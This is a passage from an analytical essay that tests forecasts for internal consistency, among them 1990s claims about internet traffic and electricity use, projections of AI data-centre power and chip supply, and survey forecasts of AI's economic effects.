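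Schrattenholzer also recalled that the designers had meant the two scenarios to have a 50 percent chance of bracketing the actual path. That probability makes the pair a forecast, despite the summary's statement that the team was making no predictions.

### Rerunning the model and checking its links

Anyone with access to a scenario's model can repeat Keepin's sensitivity test. The tester picks the inputs that experts disagree about, moves each one within the range of that disagreement, and records how the conclusions change. The results depend on which inputs move together. The IIASA team published a test in which it doubled the cost of all electricity, and demand fell by only 8 percent. But doubling every cost leaves the cheapest source cheapest, so the test could not show how easily the mix of sources would change.

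In the table of North American results, supply meets demand in all four calculations, so that conclusion holds when the costs and coal limits change. Nuclear power provides most of the electricity in only one of them, so a government should not base its reactor plans on that result. An unstable result is not necessarily inconsistent, since each of the four mixes could be consistent with its own costs. But the model cannot show which mix is best without more accurate costs than anyone had in 1981.

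Checking the links requires a diagram of the model. For each arrow, the tester alters the number at its start and checks whether the number at its end changes. If IIASA's testers had doubled the energy investment that IMPACT calculated, the growth rates would have stayed the same until somebody typed in new ones. When people transfer results by hand, the tester can ask for a log of the old value, the new value and the reason for the change. Computer code needs the same check because it can differ from the written method, as it did in the AI 2027 forecast of rapid AI progress.

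A scenario with a missing link may still be consistent, so the tester has to estimate the size of the missing effect, as with congestion in the traffic forecasts, and see whether it changes the conclusions. For North America in 1981, it might hardly have changed them. For Africa and South Asia, where energy costs would have taken almost four times as large a share of income, the assumed growth of 4.3 percent a year needed that calculation before anyone relied on it.

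## Internet traffic in the 1990s and AI data centres today

Testing the IIASA scenarios required the models' input data and a lot of work. Many claims about new technology are easier to check because each consists of a single growth rate or percentage. A tester can compound the growth rate over several years, or recalculate the percentage from the number of machines in use, and see whether the results are possible. Two widely repeated claims about the internet in the late 1990s fail such checks, and forecasts for AI data centres can be tested the same way.

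### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Odlyzko (2010) recalled on a network engineers' mailing list that the department credited the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest operators of internet backbones (the long-distance links that carry traffic between networks). The TaoSecurity blog post *Words Matter* (2003) notes that the department cited a telephone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power as its source. Commerce officials then repeated the figure in many speeches, while telecom companies kept laying cable and buying equipment for the traffic they expected.

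Traffic on US internet backbones grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, doubling every three or four months. Growth then slowed to about one doubling a year, but people kept quoting the old rate.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year (2 to the power 365/100) and about 25,000-fold in four years. The table projects traffic from the December 1996 estimate at the two growth rates and compares the results with later estimates, in terabytes (trillions of bytes) a month.

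| December | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling every year | Estimated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 19,000 | 3,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 240,000 | 6,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 3 million | 12,000 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 37 million | 24,000 | 20,000–35,000 |

About 120 million Americans were online at the end of 2000. If traffic had been 37 million terabytes a month, they would have moved an average of some 310 gigabytes each. Most people connected through a telephone modem, and the fastest modems carried 56,000 bits a second, or less than 19 gigabytes in a month of continuous use. The average user would have needed more than 16 modems running day and night.

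CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, made a similar calculation for a doubling every 90 days. Six years at that rate multiplies traffic by 16 million. Divided among a generous 500 million users, that is 1.5 million bits a second for each person around the clock. CAIDA estimated that people were mostly using slow modems for an hour a day, averaging 5,000 bits a second while connected. Over 24 hours, that averages about 200 bits a second, or one seven-thousandth of the rate the claim implied.

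Odlyzko concluded that Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran UUNET's network and business, were mostly talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about UUNET's. This reading avoids the impossible modems, and capacity can grow faster than traffic for a while, but it implies that the network was almost unused. If capacity had grown 25,000-fold in four years while traffic doubled annually, the share of capacity in use would have fallen by a factor of about 1,500. Links that were 15 percent full in 1996 would have been 0.01 percent full in 2000.

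### Estimating traffic without the companies' records

People outside the industry could not look up the true figure. The US government's NSFNET backbone had public traffic counts, but it closed in 1995, and the commercial operators that took over did not release theirs. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, therefore estimated traffic from the capacity of the backbone links and how heavily operators used them. They concluded that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year. In later work they found similar growth at individual institutions that kept good records, and Odlyzko gave the Swiss academic network SWITCH as an example.

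Their upper estimate for each year is at least 60 percent above the lower one, but this imprecision hardly mattered because by 2000 the popular claim was more than a thousand times too high. Even earlier, the consulting firms Probe Research and Ovum had published growth rates close to one doubling a year, so investors could have found a second opinion.

O'Dell was still presenting the fast rate in a talk at Stanford in May 2000. In 2005 slides for the University of Minnesota, Odlyzko wrote that the talk contained "blatant contradictions" and that nobody in the audience pointed them out. He also blamed the telecom crash on business plans made in "willful ignorance of reality". The doubling claim was probably only one cause of the crash, but it gave companies a reason to build for customers who did not exist.

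### How much electricity the internet used

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in *Forbes*. The text appears in Mills and Lovins (1999), *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. Huber and Mills estimated that creating, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. Their article summarized a longer report in which Mills claimed that the internet used about 8 percent of US electricity in 1998 and that the whole "digital economy" used 13 percent. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in *American Scientist*, describes a web search for the 8 percent figure in which every source traced back to Huber and Mills.

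The coal figure and the 8 percent are hard to reconcile. A power station burns roughly a pound of coal to produce a kilowatt-hour, so by the article's figures a kilowatt-hour handled 2 megabytes. At the end of 1998, US backbones carried 5,000 to 8,000 terabytes a month. A year of that traffic would have taken 30 to 48 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 1 percent of the roughly 3,500 billion that Americans used. Both of Mills's figures can be right only if the country moved six to nine times as much data as the backbones carried. Some data never left local networks, so the mismatch is a reason to doubt the figures but does not disprove them.

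Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the 8 percent by multiplying the number of devices by the watts each one draws and the hours it runs. As an invented example, 100 million computers that draw 100 watts each for 2,500 hours a year use 25 billion kilowatt-hours, or 0.7 percent of the national total. To reach 8 percent, the same computers would have to run all year and draw 320 watts each. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999) replaced Mills's assumptions with measurements and cut his total by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 percent of US electricity. Some of his individual figures were more than ten times too high.

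*Energy End-Use Forecasting* reports a broader count by the laboratory, which found that all US office equipment, whether or not it was connected to the internet, used about 2 percent of the country's electricity. Electricity use by office equipment in commercial buildings was within 15 percent of the laboratory's 1995 prediction, and the gap arose mainly because more people than expected left computers and printers on overnight. The prediction, made five years ahead, supports the counting method better than the dispute with Mills does, since neither side could have adjusted it to win an argument.

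The rebuttal had limited effect on public opinion. In 2000 Koomey complained in a paper for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that an analysis based on "demonstrably incorrect data" had become conventional wisdom. Huber and Mills had also projected that half of the electric grid would power the digital economy within a decade. NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, compares this with data centres' actual share in 2010, about 2 percent. Data centres are only part of the digital economy, but computers in homes and offices could not have accounted for the other 48 percent.

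### American forecasts and the world's chips

Koomey could count machines that people already owned, but most of the machines in a forecast for 2030 don't exist yet, so a tester has to check whether factories can make them. The consultancy London Economics International (2025) made this check for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American environmental group, in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections*.

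The consultants added up the data centre forecasts from grid operators and utilities that cover 77 percent of the US electricity system, using the lowest forecast where a forecaster gave several. Demand in these forecasts rises by 57 gigawatts, from just under 9 in 2024 to about 65 in 2030. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for about half a million homes in Georgia on a peak summer day.

The next step is to convert the electricity into a number of chips. London Economics estimated that each new AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, would need a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts by 2030. The forecasts therefore required an average of 5.8 million new chips a year in the United States alone. Nvidia, AMD and Intel had shipped 3.85 million data centre chips worldwide in 2023. London Economics assumed output would grow by an average of 10.7 percent a year, reaching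 7.9 million chips in 2030. All the chips made from 2025 to 2030 could then use 63 gigawatts.

London Economics concluded that developers could not build all the American data centres in the forecasts, because those data centres would have to buy 90 percent of the world's chip supply. The United States had slightly less than half of world demand at the time, and Europe, China and the Gulf states were all planning data centres of their own.

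### One data centre in several forecasts

Part of the excess may be double counting, because a developer who wants one data centre can ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever power arrives first. Asking commits the developer to little, since developers generally sign binding contracts only after the utility has quoted a price and a date. London Economics cites a former Google engineering director who put the number of requests at five to ten times the number of data centres under construction. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, cannot check whether a project in one utility's territory has also applied in another's.

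Utilities try to correct for this by giving each early request a probability, but the correction can fail when each utility works alone. Suppose a developer who needs 1 gigawatt applies to four utilities, and each thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning the project. Each adds half a gigawatt to its forecast, so the national total rises by 2 gigawatts. Only one site will go ahead, so the four probabilities should add up to at most 100 percent. No utility has made an obvious mistake, and the error appears only when someone adds up the forecasts.

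The utilities have little reason to look for it, because regulators usually let them earn a return on what they build, and other customers carry most of the cost if a data centre never arrives. The chief executive of the power company NextEra said the cost of a gas plant had risen from 785 dollars per kilowatt in 2022 to 2,400. At that price, 57 gigawatts of gas plants would cost about 137 billion dollars, not including power lines or pipelines.

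These incentives make over-forecasting likely, but they aren't enough to estimate its size. The 57 gigawatts already reflect some utilities' discounts for doubtful projects, so dividing the figure by five or ten isn't justified. The comparison with chips was meant to give an independent limit, but its weak point was the forecast of chip output.

### When the supply forecast is too low

London Economics took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, but AI chip production can grow much faster because manufacturers can switch factory space from other chips to AI chips. The company's starting figure also left out the chips that Google and Amazon design. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, up 65 percent in three months. Four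 quarters at that level would be 3.2 million chips from one supplier, compared with the roughly 5.6 million London Economics had allowed for the whole world in 2026.

The research group Epoch AI tracks sales of AI chips. To estimate their power demand, it multiplies the number of each type sold by its rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. All the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at full power at once.

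That figure is a stock, and the comparison with London Economics needs a yearly flow. Epoch's growth rates give a rough one:

1. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.
2. Chips also do more with each watt. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports. These rates are 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so computing per watt improves about 1.43-fold.
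3. The electrical power of new chips therefore grows about 1.75-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.43).
4. In a series that grows 1.75-fold a year, the latest year makes up 43 percent of the running total (1 − 1/1.75). Chips sold in 2025 would then account for about 13 of the 30 gigawatts.

London Economics had assumed under 8 gigawatts for 2025. Even if sales stayed at 13 gigawatts a year, the world would gain 78 gigawatts from 2025 to 2030. The American share also turned out larger than the consultants assumed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. At that share, the United States would get 56 of the 78 gigawatts, close to the 57 in the forecasts.

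The match is partly luck, since the chip estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* typically have a margin of error of about 1.5-fold in either direction. If the true figure for 2025 was closer to 9 gigawatts than 13, sales would have to grow by about 17 percent a year to meet the American forecasts, which is still far below the recent rate.

London Economics ignored retired chips, whose replacements use up factory output without adding to electricity demand. If all 30 gigawatts of chips sold through 2025 stopped working by 2030, sales would need to grow by about 13 percent a year from the 13-gigawatt level. Faster growth in chip sales has resolved the contradiction London Economics found, so chip supply is no longer a good reason to reject the regional forecasts.

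### Paying for the chips

The chips also have to generate revenue. According to Epoch AI, the combined capital investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed what they took in from operations by the third quarter of 2026. This is consistent with accounting identities because companies can borrow, sell shares or use savings to cover the difference. A scenario in which the spending continues must include that funding, and eventually the revenue to repay it.

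Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent annual return, each year's investment must bring in about 0.37 percent of GDP in each of those years, after electricity, wages and other running costs. If companies keep investing at the same pace, five years' worth of equipment will be in use at once, and it must earn about 1.85 percent of GDP a year. The figure is lower if we account for buildings lasting longer than chips, and higher if investment keeps growing.

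Customers can be anywhere in the world, so a sum equal to 1.85 percent of American GDP is possible. They also seem to want more AI than companies can supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Each chip can also serve more customers as hardware improves. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

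Even if demand is strong, total spending may not grow, because prices may fall as fast as usage rises. In the short run, financing seems to be available. An Epoch case study of the AI company Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. A scenario that runs to 2030 still needs to specify who the customers are and how much they spend. This is a difficulty for the 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis memo, because the layoffs it describes reduce consumers' incomes.

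### Which numbers add up in late 2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the extra 500 terawatt-hours is an average of 57 gigawatts. If data centres use 65 percent of their capacity on average, this increase requires about 88 gigawatts of new capacity.

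The American forecasts fall just within this total. They rise by roughly 48 gigawatts, leaving out 2025, which the IEA counts as already past. Adding the same growth for the 23 percent of the electricity system that London Economics could not cover brings the rise to about 62 gigawatts. This is 70 percent of the world increase, close to the American share of recent AI chips. At 80 percent use, the world would add only 71 gigawatts, and the United States would take 87 percent of them. The sum of all requests for grid connections, which is several times the number of real projects, would exceed the world increase on any reasonable assumption.

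Chip sales are harder to reconcile with the IEA's figure. The IEA expects AI's annual electricity use to rise by 375 terawatt-hours by 2030, which would take about 66 gigawatts of new capacity at 65 percent use. If the total power draw of new chips keeps growing 1.75-fold a year, manufacturers will sell about 23 gigawatts of chips in 2026 and 40 in 2027. Those two years of sales would add 63 gigawatts, nearly all the capacity needed by 2030.

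Something must therefore change before 2030. Chip sales may level off, many chips may sit idle or replace older ones, or the world's data centres may use far more electricity than the IEA expects. The IEA pointed to slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. London Economics had already reported waits of about three years for large gas turbines and transformers. It expected a shortage of chips, but the shortage may turn out to be of sites with enough power to run them.

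The sizes of individual sites are the most reliable AI figures, because satellite images and building permits document them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site has 824. About four in five of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest planned site that Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The 57 gigawatts in the American forecasts would supply about 21 data centres of that size, including cooling and other overheads.

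Growth rates for sites need the same care as the 100-day doubling. Epoch analyses the ten-month doubling in site power only through 2028. Extending that trend from New Carlisle to November 2030 gives a single data centre of about 29 gigawatts, almost the peak demand of New York State. Even by spring 2028, the trend gives about 3.6 gigawatts, well above the size planned for Fairwater. A scenario that relies on the ten-month doubling after 2027 therefore needs sites that nobody had started building by November 2026, and enough electricity to run them.

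## What economists expect from AI, checked for coherence

Testers could compare data centre forecasts with chip sales and building permits. No such records exist yet for AI's effect on the American economy in 2030 or 2050, but a tester can still compare a forecaster's answers with one another. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected enough linked answers for this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and ran coherence checks on them before publishing.

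### Who answered, and what they forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists ran the survey from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, according to the institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The team invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3 percent) completed the questionnaire, which took about eight hours. After the team removed people who did not meet its criteria, the sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public.

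The economists who took part were younger and more often European than the invited group as a whole, and only two came from the team's list of well-known economists. The team gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents to correct for this, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a stronger interest in AI.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone was using it that way:

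- **Slow:** AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer, writes prize-quality novels and shortens years of research to months or days.

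The economists imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario that best matched reality, and estimated the chance that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. On average, they gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent.

An earlier survey asked what share of a panel would choose each scenario, and the average answers were 29.8, 47.9 and 22.3 percent. These shares differ from the probability that each scenario will be the most common choice. A forecaster who was sure of this split would give the moderate scenario a 100 percent chance and the rapid scenario no chance. The institute first reported the shares as probabilities, then corrected the wording after readers pointed out the difference. Respondents to the new survey saw the earlier averages beside the question, which may have influenced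 their answers.

The probabilities are also dated. When another panel answered the same question in February 2026, its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

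The median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, while most official and private forecasts were close to 2 percent. In the scenario with rapid AI progress, the figure was 3.3 percent, rising to 3.5 percent for 2045 to 2049. Economists also forecast the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025. They expected it to fall to 61.0 percent at the start of 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050, or to 59.3 and 55.0 percent if AI progress is rapid.

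Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario. They reached this figure by subtracting the rapid forecast for 2050 from the slow one (59.2 percent) and applying the 4.2-point difference to 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million. Because the slow scenario also includes some AI progress, this is the effect of faster AI, not of AI as a whole.

### The law of total probability

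The law of total probability applies when a set of scenarios covers every possibility and no two of them can both happen. The chance of an event is then its chance in each scenario, multiplied by the chance of that scenario and added up:

P(A) = P(A | slow) × P(slow) + P(A | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(A | rapid) × P(rapid)

Suppose an economist gives each scenario its average probability and thinks growth has a 10 percent chance of exceeding 3 percent if AI progress is slow, 30 percent if it is moderate and 60 percent if it is rapid. The overall chance must then be 26 percent. If the economist says 40 percent, at least one of the answers is wrong.

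Overall expected growth is the average of expected growth in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' median growth forecasts for the three scenarios were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent. The weighted average is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent, almost exactly their overall forecast of 2.5 percent.

This result helps explain a tension that Karger and colleagues noticed. Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet their overall forecast was close to the recent trend. The two are compatible because the economists expected even very capable AI to add little to growth by 2030, mainly since firms take a long time to adopt new technology. Doubling the chance of the rapid scenario to 28 percent, and lowering the chance of the slow one by the same amount, would raise the average by less than 0.2 points. Anyone who thinks 2.5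 percent is too low therefore has to dispute the growth forecast within each scenario.

The same sum works less well for some of the other outcomes. The table uses the economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percent. The paper does not include the weighted averages.

| Forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
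| Labour force participation | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Unemployment | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| AI's share of US electricity | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0 | 12.9 | 24.2 | 12.6 | 10.1 |

Economists' overall productivity forecast equals their forecast for slow AI progress, although they thought faster progress was more likely than not. Many may have answered the overall question by extending the recent trend of 1.94 percent. Karger and colleagues suspect a similar effect across their results, because the questionnaire displayed historical data prominently.

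Each economist's forecasts could be coherent despite the mismatch, because respondents gave medians and the weighted-average rule holds only for means. Suppose growth has an 86 percent chance of being close to 2 percent and a 14 percent chance of being close to 20 percent. The mean is about 4.5 percent, but the median is still about 2 percent. A small chance of an extreme result can therefore make the weighted average higher than the overall median forecast, even when the forecasts are coherent. This may explain the gap for work hours, where the rapid figure is far above the others.

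### Seven flags

Karger and colleagues checked each person's own answers, which avoids mixing medians from different people. They applied seven tests, or flags, only to each person's middle estimate. Several flags detect unusual opinions or typing errors, so a coherent forecaster could trigger them.

| Flag | What triggers it | Could a coherent forecaster trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overall forecast is very far from the weighted average of the scenario forecasts | Only with a chance of extreme results |
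| 2 | The overall forecast is outside the range of the three scenario forecasts | No |
| 3 | The forecasts do not rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid | Yes, if rapid progress causes unrest that hurts growth |
| 4 | AI's effect has the opposite direction to the one most people gave, where over 85 percent agree | Yes, by disagreeing with the majority |
| 5 | AI's effect changes direction between 2030 and 2050 | Yes, if AI raises unemployment at first and later lowers it |
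| 6 | A forecast is outside set limits, such as −2 to 30 percent for GDP growth | Yes, by expecting something extreme |
| 7 | Unemployment and three groups of jobs add up to more than 100 percent of the labour force | Only in contrived cases |

Flag 1 tests answers against the law of total probability, but its printed threshold makes it almost useless. It flags an answer only if the gap between the overall forecast and the average of the scenario forecasts is more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecasts growth of 2.5 percent would be flagged only if their scenario forecasts averaged more than 15 percent or less than −10 percent. With an overall participation forecast of 61 percent, the average would have to be above 366 percent, which is impossible. Both published editions print the formula this way. The team may have meant 5 percent of the forecast, which would flag any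 gap above 0.125 points in the growth example. At that threshold, the economists' median growth forecasts would pass and their productivity forecasts would fail.

Flag 2 is stricter and is valid for medians as well as means. If the median is at least 2 percent in every scenario, growth has at least an even chance of reaching 2 percent whichever scenario happens, so the overall median can't be below 2 percent. By the same argument, the overall median can't be above the highest scenario median.

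The team emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers had triggered a flag, explained the test and invited them to revise their answers, but told them they could keep any that reflected their real view. It then excluded people who still failed Flag 2, but only for the outcome and year in question. It did not exclude anyone for failing the other six flags.

The charts include only people with usable answers for both 2030 and 2050. For GDP growth, that leaves 64 of the 69 economists and 261 of the 401 members of the public. For participation, it leaves 60 and 226. The charts exclude a larger share of the public partly because the team did not give them a chance to revise their answers. The exclusions also explain why the institute's summary gives 59.1 percent for participation in the rapid scenario in 2030, while the paper's text, which uses everyone with an answer for 2030, gives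 59.3.

The revisions and exclusions hardly changed the group results. Economists' overall growth forecasts stayed at 2.5 percent for both years, and their rapid forecast for 2030 fell from 3.5 to 3.3 percent. Their overall participation forecast for 2050 fell from 58.8 to 58.3 percent. The largest change in a growth forecast was half a percentage point, in the superforecasters' and the public's rapid forecasts for 2050. A few odd answers at either end have little effect on a median. The stability is therefore little guide to how coherent individual respondents were, or whether the coherent ones will turn out to be more accurate.

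### A spread that cannot exist

Another test used the respondents' uncertainty about GDP growth and four other outcomes. They gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, but not for the slow and moderate ones. Karger and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each set of three estimates and calculated what the slow and moderate scenarios together would have to look like for the forecasts to be consistent.

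The calculation uses variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If p is the chance of the rapid scenario, the overall variance has three parts:

overall variance = p × (variance if rapid) + (1 − p) × (variance if not rapid) + p × (1 − p) × (difference between the two means)²

The only unknown in the equation is the variance if progress is not rapid, so we can calculate it from the person's answers. A variance is an average of squared distances, so it cannot be negative.

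A hypothetical forecaster gives 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates for growth of 2, 2.5 and 3 percent overall, and of 2, 4 and 6 percent in a rapid scenario that has a 30 percent chance of happening. With normal (bell-shaped) curves, the overall variance is 0.15, but the spread within the rapid scenario alone contributes 0.73. The variance if progress is not rapid would have to be −2.2, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. The estimates are inconsistent even without assuming normal curves. Growth has an even chance of exceeding 4 percent in the rapid scenario, so the overall chance of growth above 4 percent must be at least 15 percent. But according to the forecaster's overall estimates, there is only a 10 percent chance of growth above 3 percent.

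The seven flags could miss this. If the forecaster's middle estimates for the slow and moderate scenarios are 1.8 and 2.2 percent, with chances of 40 and 30 percent, the weighted average is 2.58 percent and the estimates are in the expected order. The economists' median answers easily pass the variance test, and imply that growth has a standard deviation of about one percentage point if progress is not rapid.

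It is unclear how many individual economists failed the coherence check, because the paper gives conflicting figures. The text of the March 2026 edition gives 11 to 21 percent of economists' distributions as incoherent, depending on the outcome and year. The appendix table gives 6 to 16 percent for economists, 0 to 17 percent for superforecasters, 10 to 30 percent for AI experts and 22 to 42 percent for the public. None of these ranges matches the text. The table is more credible because it lists a figure for each outcome and year. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may come from the fitted curves rather than from the person's beliefs.

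The study excluded the failing distributions from its analysis of why economists disagree. For growth to 2030, disagreement about what happens within a scenario made up 16.1 percent of the total variance, and disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is, only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The study concluded that economists disagree mostly about AI's economic effects and much less about how fast AI will improve.

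The method is slightly biased toward this conclusion because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. A quarter of economists gave slow progress less than a 17 percent chance, and a quarter gave it 60 percent or more. The method counts this disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economics. But the growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so correcting for the bias would probably move only one or two of the 16 points.

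Disagreement between other groups may have a different source. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's staff are not a neutral sample, but the result does not contradict the one for economists, which concerned disagreement within a single group.

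### Growth, productivity and jobs

None of the seven flags compares growth with jobs. Output growth is approximately productivity growth plus employment growth, which is the growth-rate version of the identity that the opening scenario of office automation violated. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for almost everything in this identity but did not publish a check against it.

In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were in the labour force and about 4 percent of those were unemployed, so 60.1 percent of adults had jobs. In the rapid scenario, participation is 59.3 percent and unemployment is 6 percent at the start of 2030, so the share of adults with jobs falls to 55.7 percent, or by 1.5 percent a year. Assuming the adult population grows by 0.5 percent a year, employment falls by about 1 percent a year. Combined with the 3.2 percent annual productivity growth the economists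 forecast, this implies that output grows by 2.2 percent a year, but they forecast 3.3 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for each scenario, in percent a year.

| Scenario | Productivity growth | Employment growth | Sum | Forecast GDP growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Moderate | 2.5 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Rapid | 3.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
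| Overall forecast | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

This is not proof of a contradiction, since medians across people need not obey an identity that every one of those people obeys. Suppose three economists make these forecasts:

| | Productivity growth | Employment growth | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A | 3.2 | −2.0 | 1.2 |
| Economist B | 4.3 | −1.0 | 3.3 |
| Economist C | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
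| Median | 3.2 | −1.0 | 3.3 |

Each economist's numbers add up, but the medians are the same as in the rapid scenario and miss by 1.1 points.

The gap could also reflect how the quantities are measured. Employees might work longer hours, and common measures of US productivity leave out government. Faster population growth would help, but closing the gap in the rapid scenario this way would take growth of 1.6 percent a year, a rate the United States has not reached since the 1970s. A fixed difference in measurement would affect every scenario equally, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points as AI progress gets faster. Some respondents may have raised their growth forecasts to account for better AI without subtracting the workers they expected to leave the workforce.

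The survey's breakdown by growth forecast gives some indication of whether individual economists' forecasts were consistent. About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5 percent a year in the rapid scenario, and their median participation forecast was 56.6 percent, compared with 60.0 percent for the others. With 6 percent unemployment and the same population growth, employment would fall by about 1.9 percent a year. Growth of 5 percent would then require productivity growth of almost 7 percent, more than twice the median forecast. Some of these economists may have forecast that much, and applying the identity to each person's answers would show how many did. This check is needed because a questionnaire, unlike an equilibrium model, doesn't ensure that the answers satisfy the identity.

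### Every task and every occupation

Some contradictions appear only in a comparison of groups that answered different questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some estimated when unaided AI will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for every occupation.

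An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. A different group answered each question, as in the experiment about Poland, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that full automation of labour is forecast for a later date because it also requires firms to deploy the technology. People often think about jobs that way, but the survey asked only when machines capable of full automation could be built. Respondents may have considered deployment anyway. "Every task" may also have made them think of short pieces of office work, and "any occupation" of surgeons or chefs.

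The survey also asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Someone who answers 2047 when asked for the year with a 50 percent chance should answer 50 percent when asked about 2047. In AI Impacts' surveys, people asked about fixed years have tended to give answers that imply later dates.

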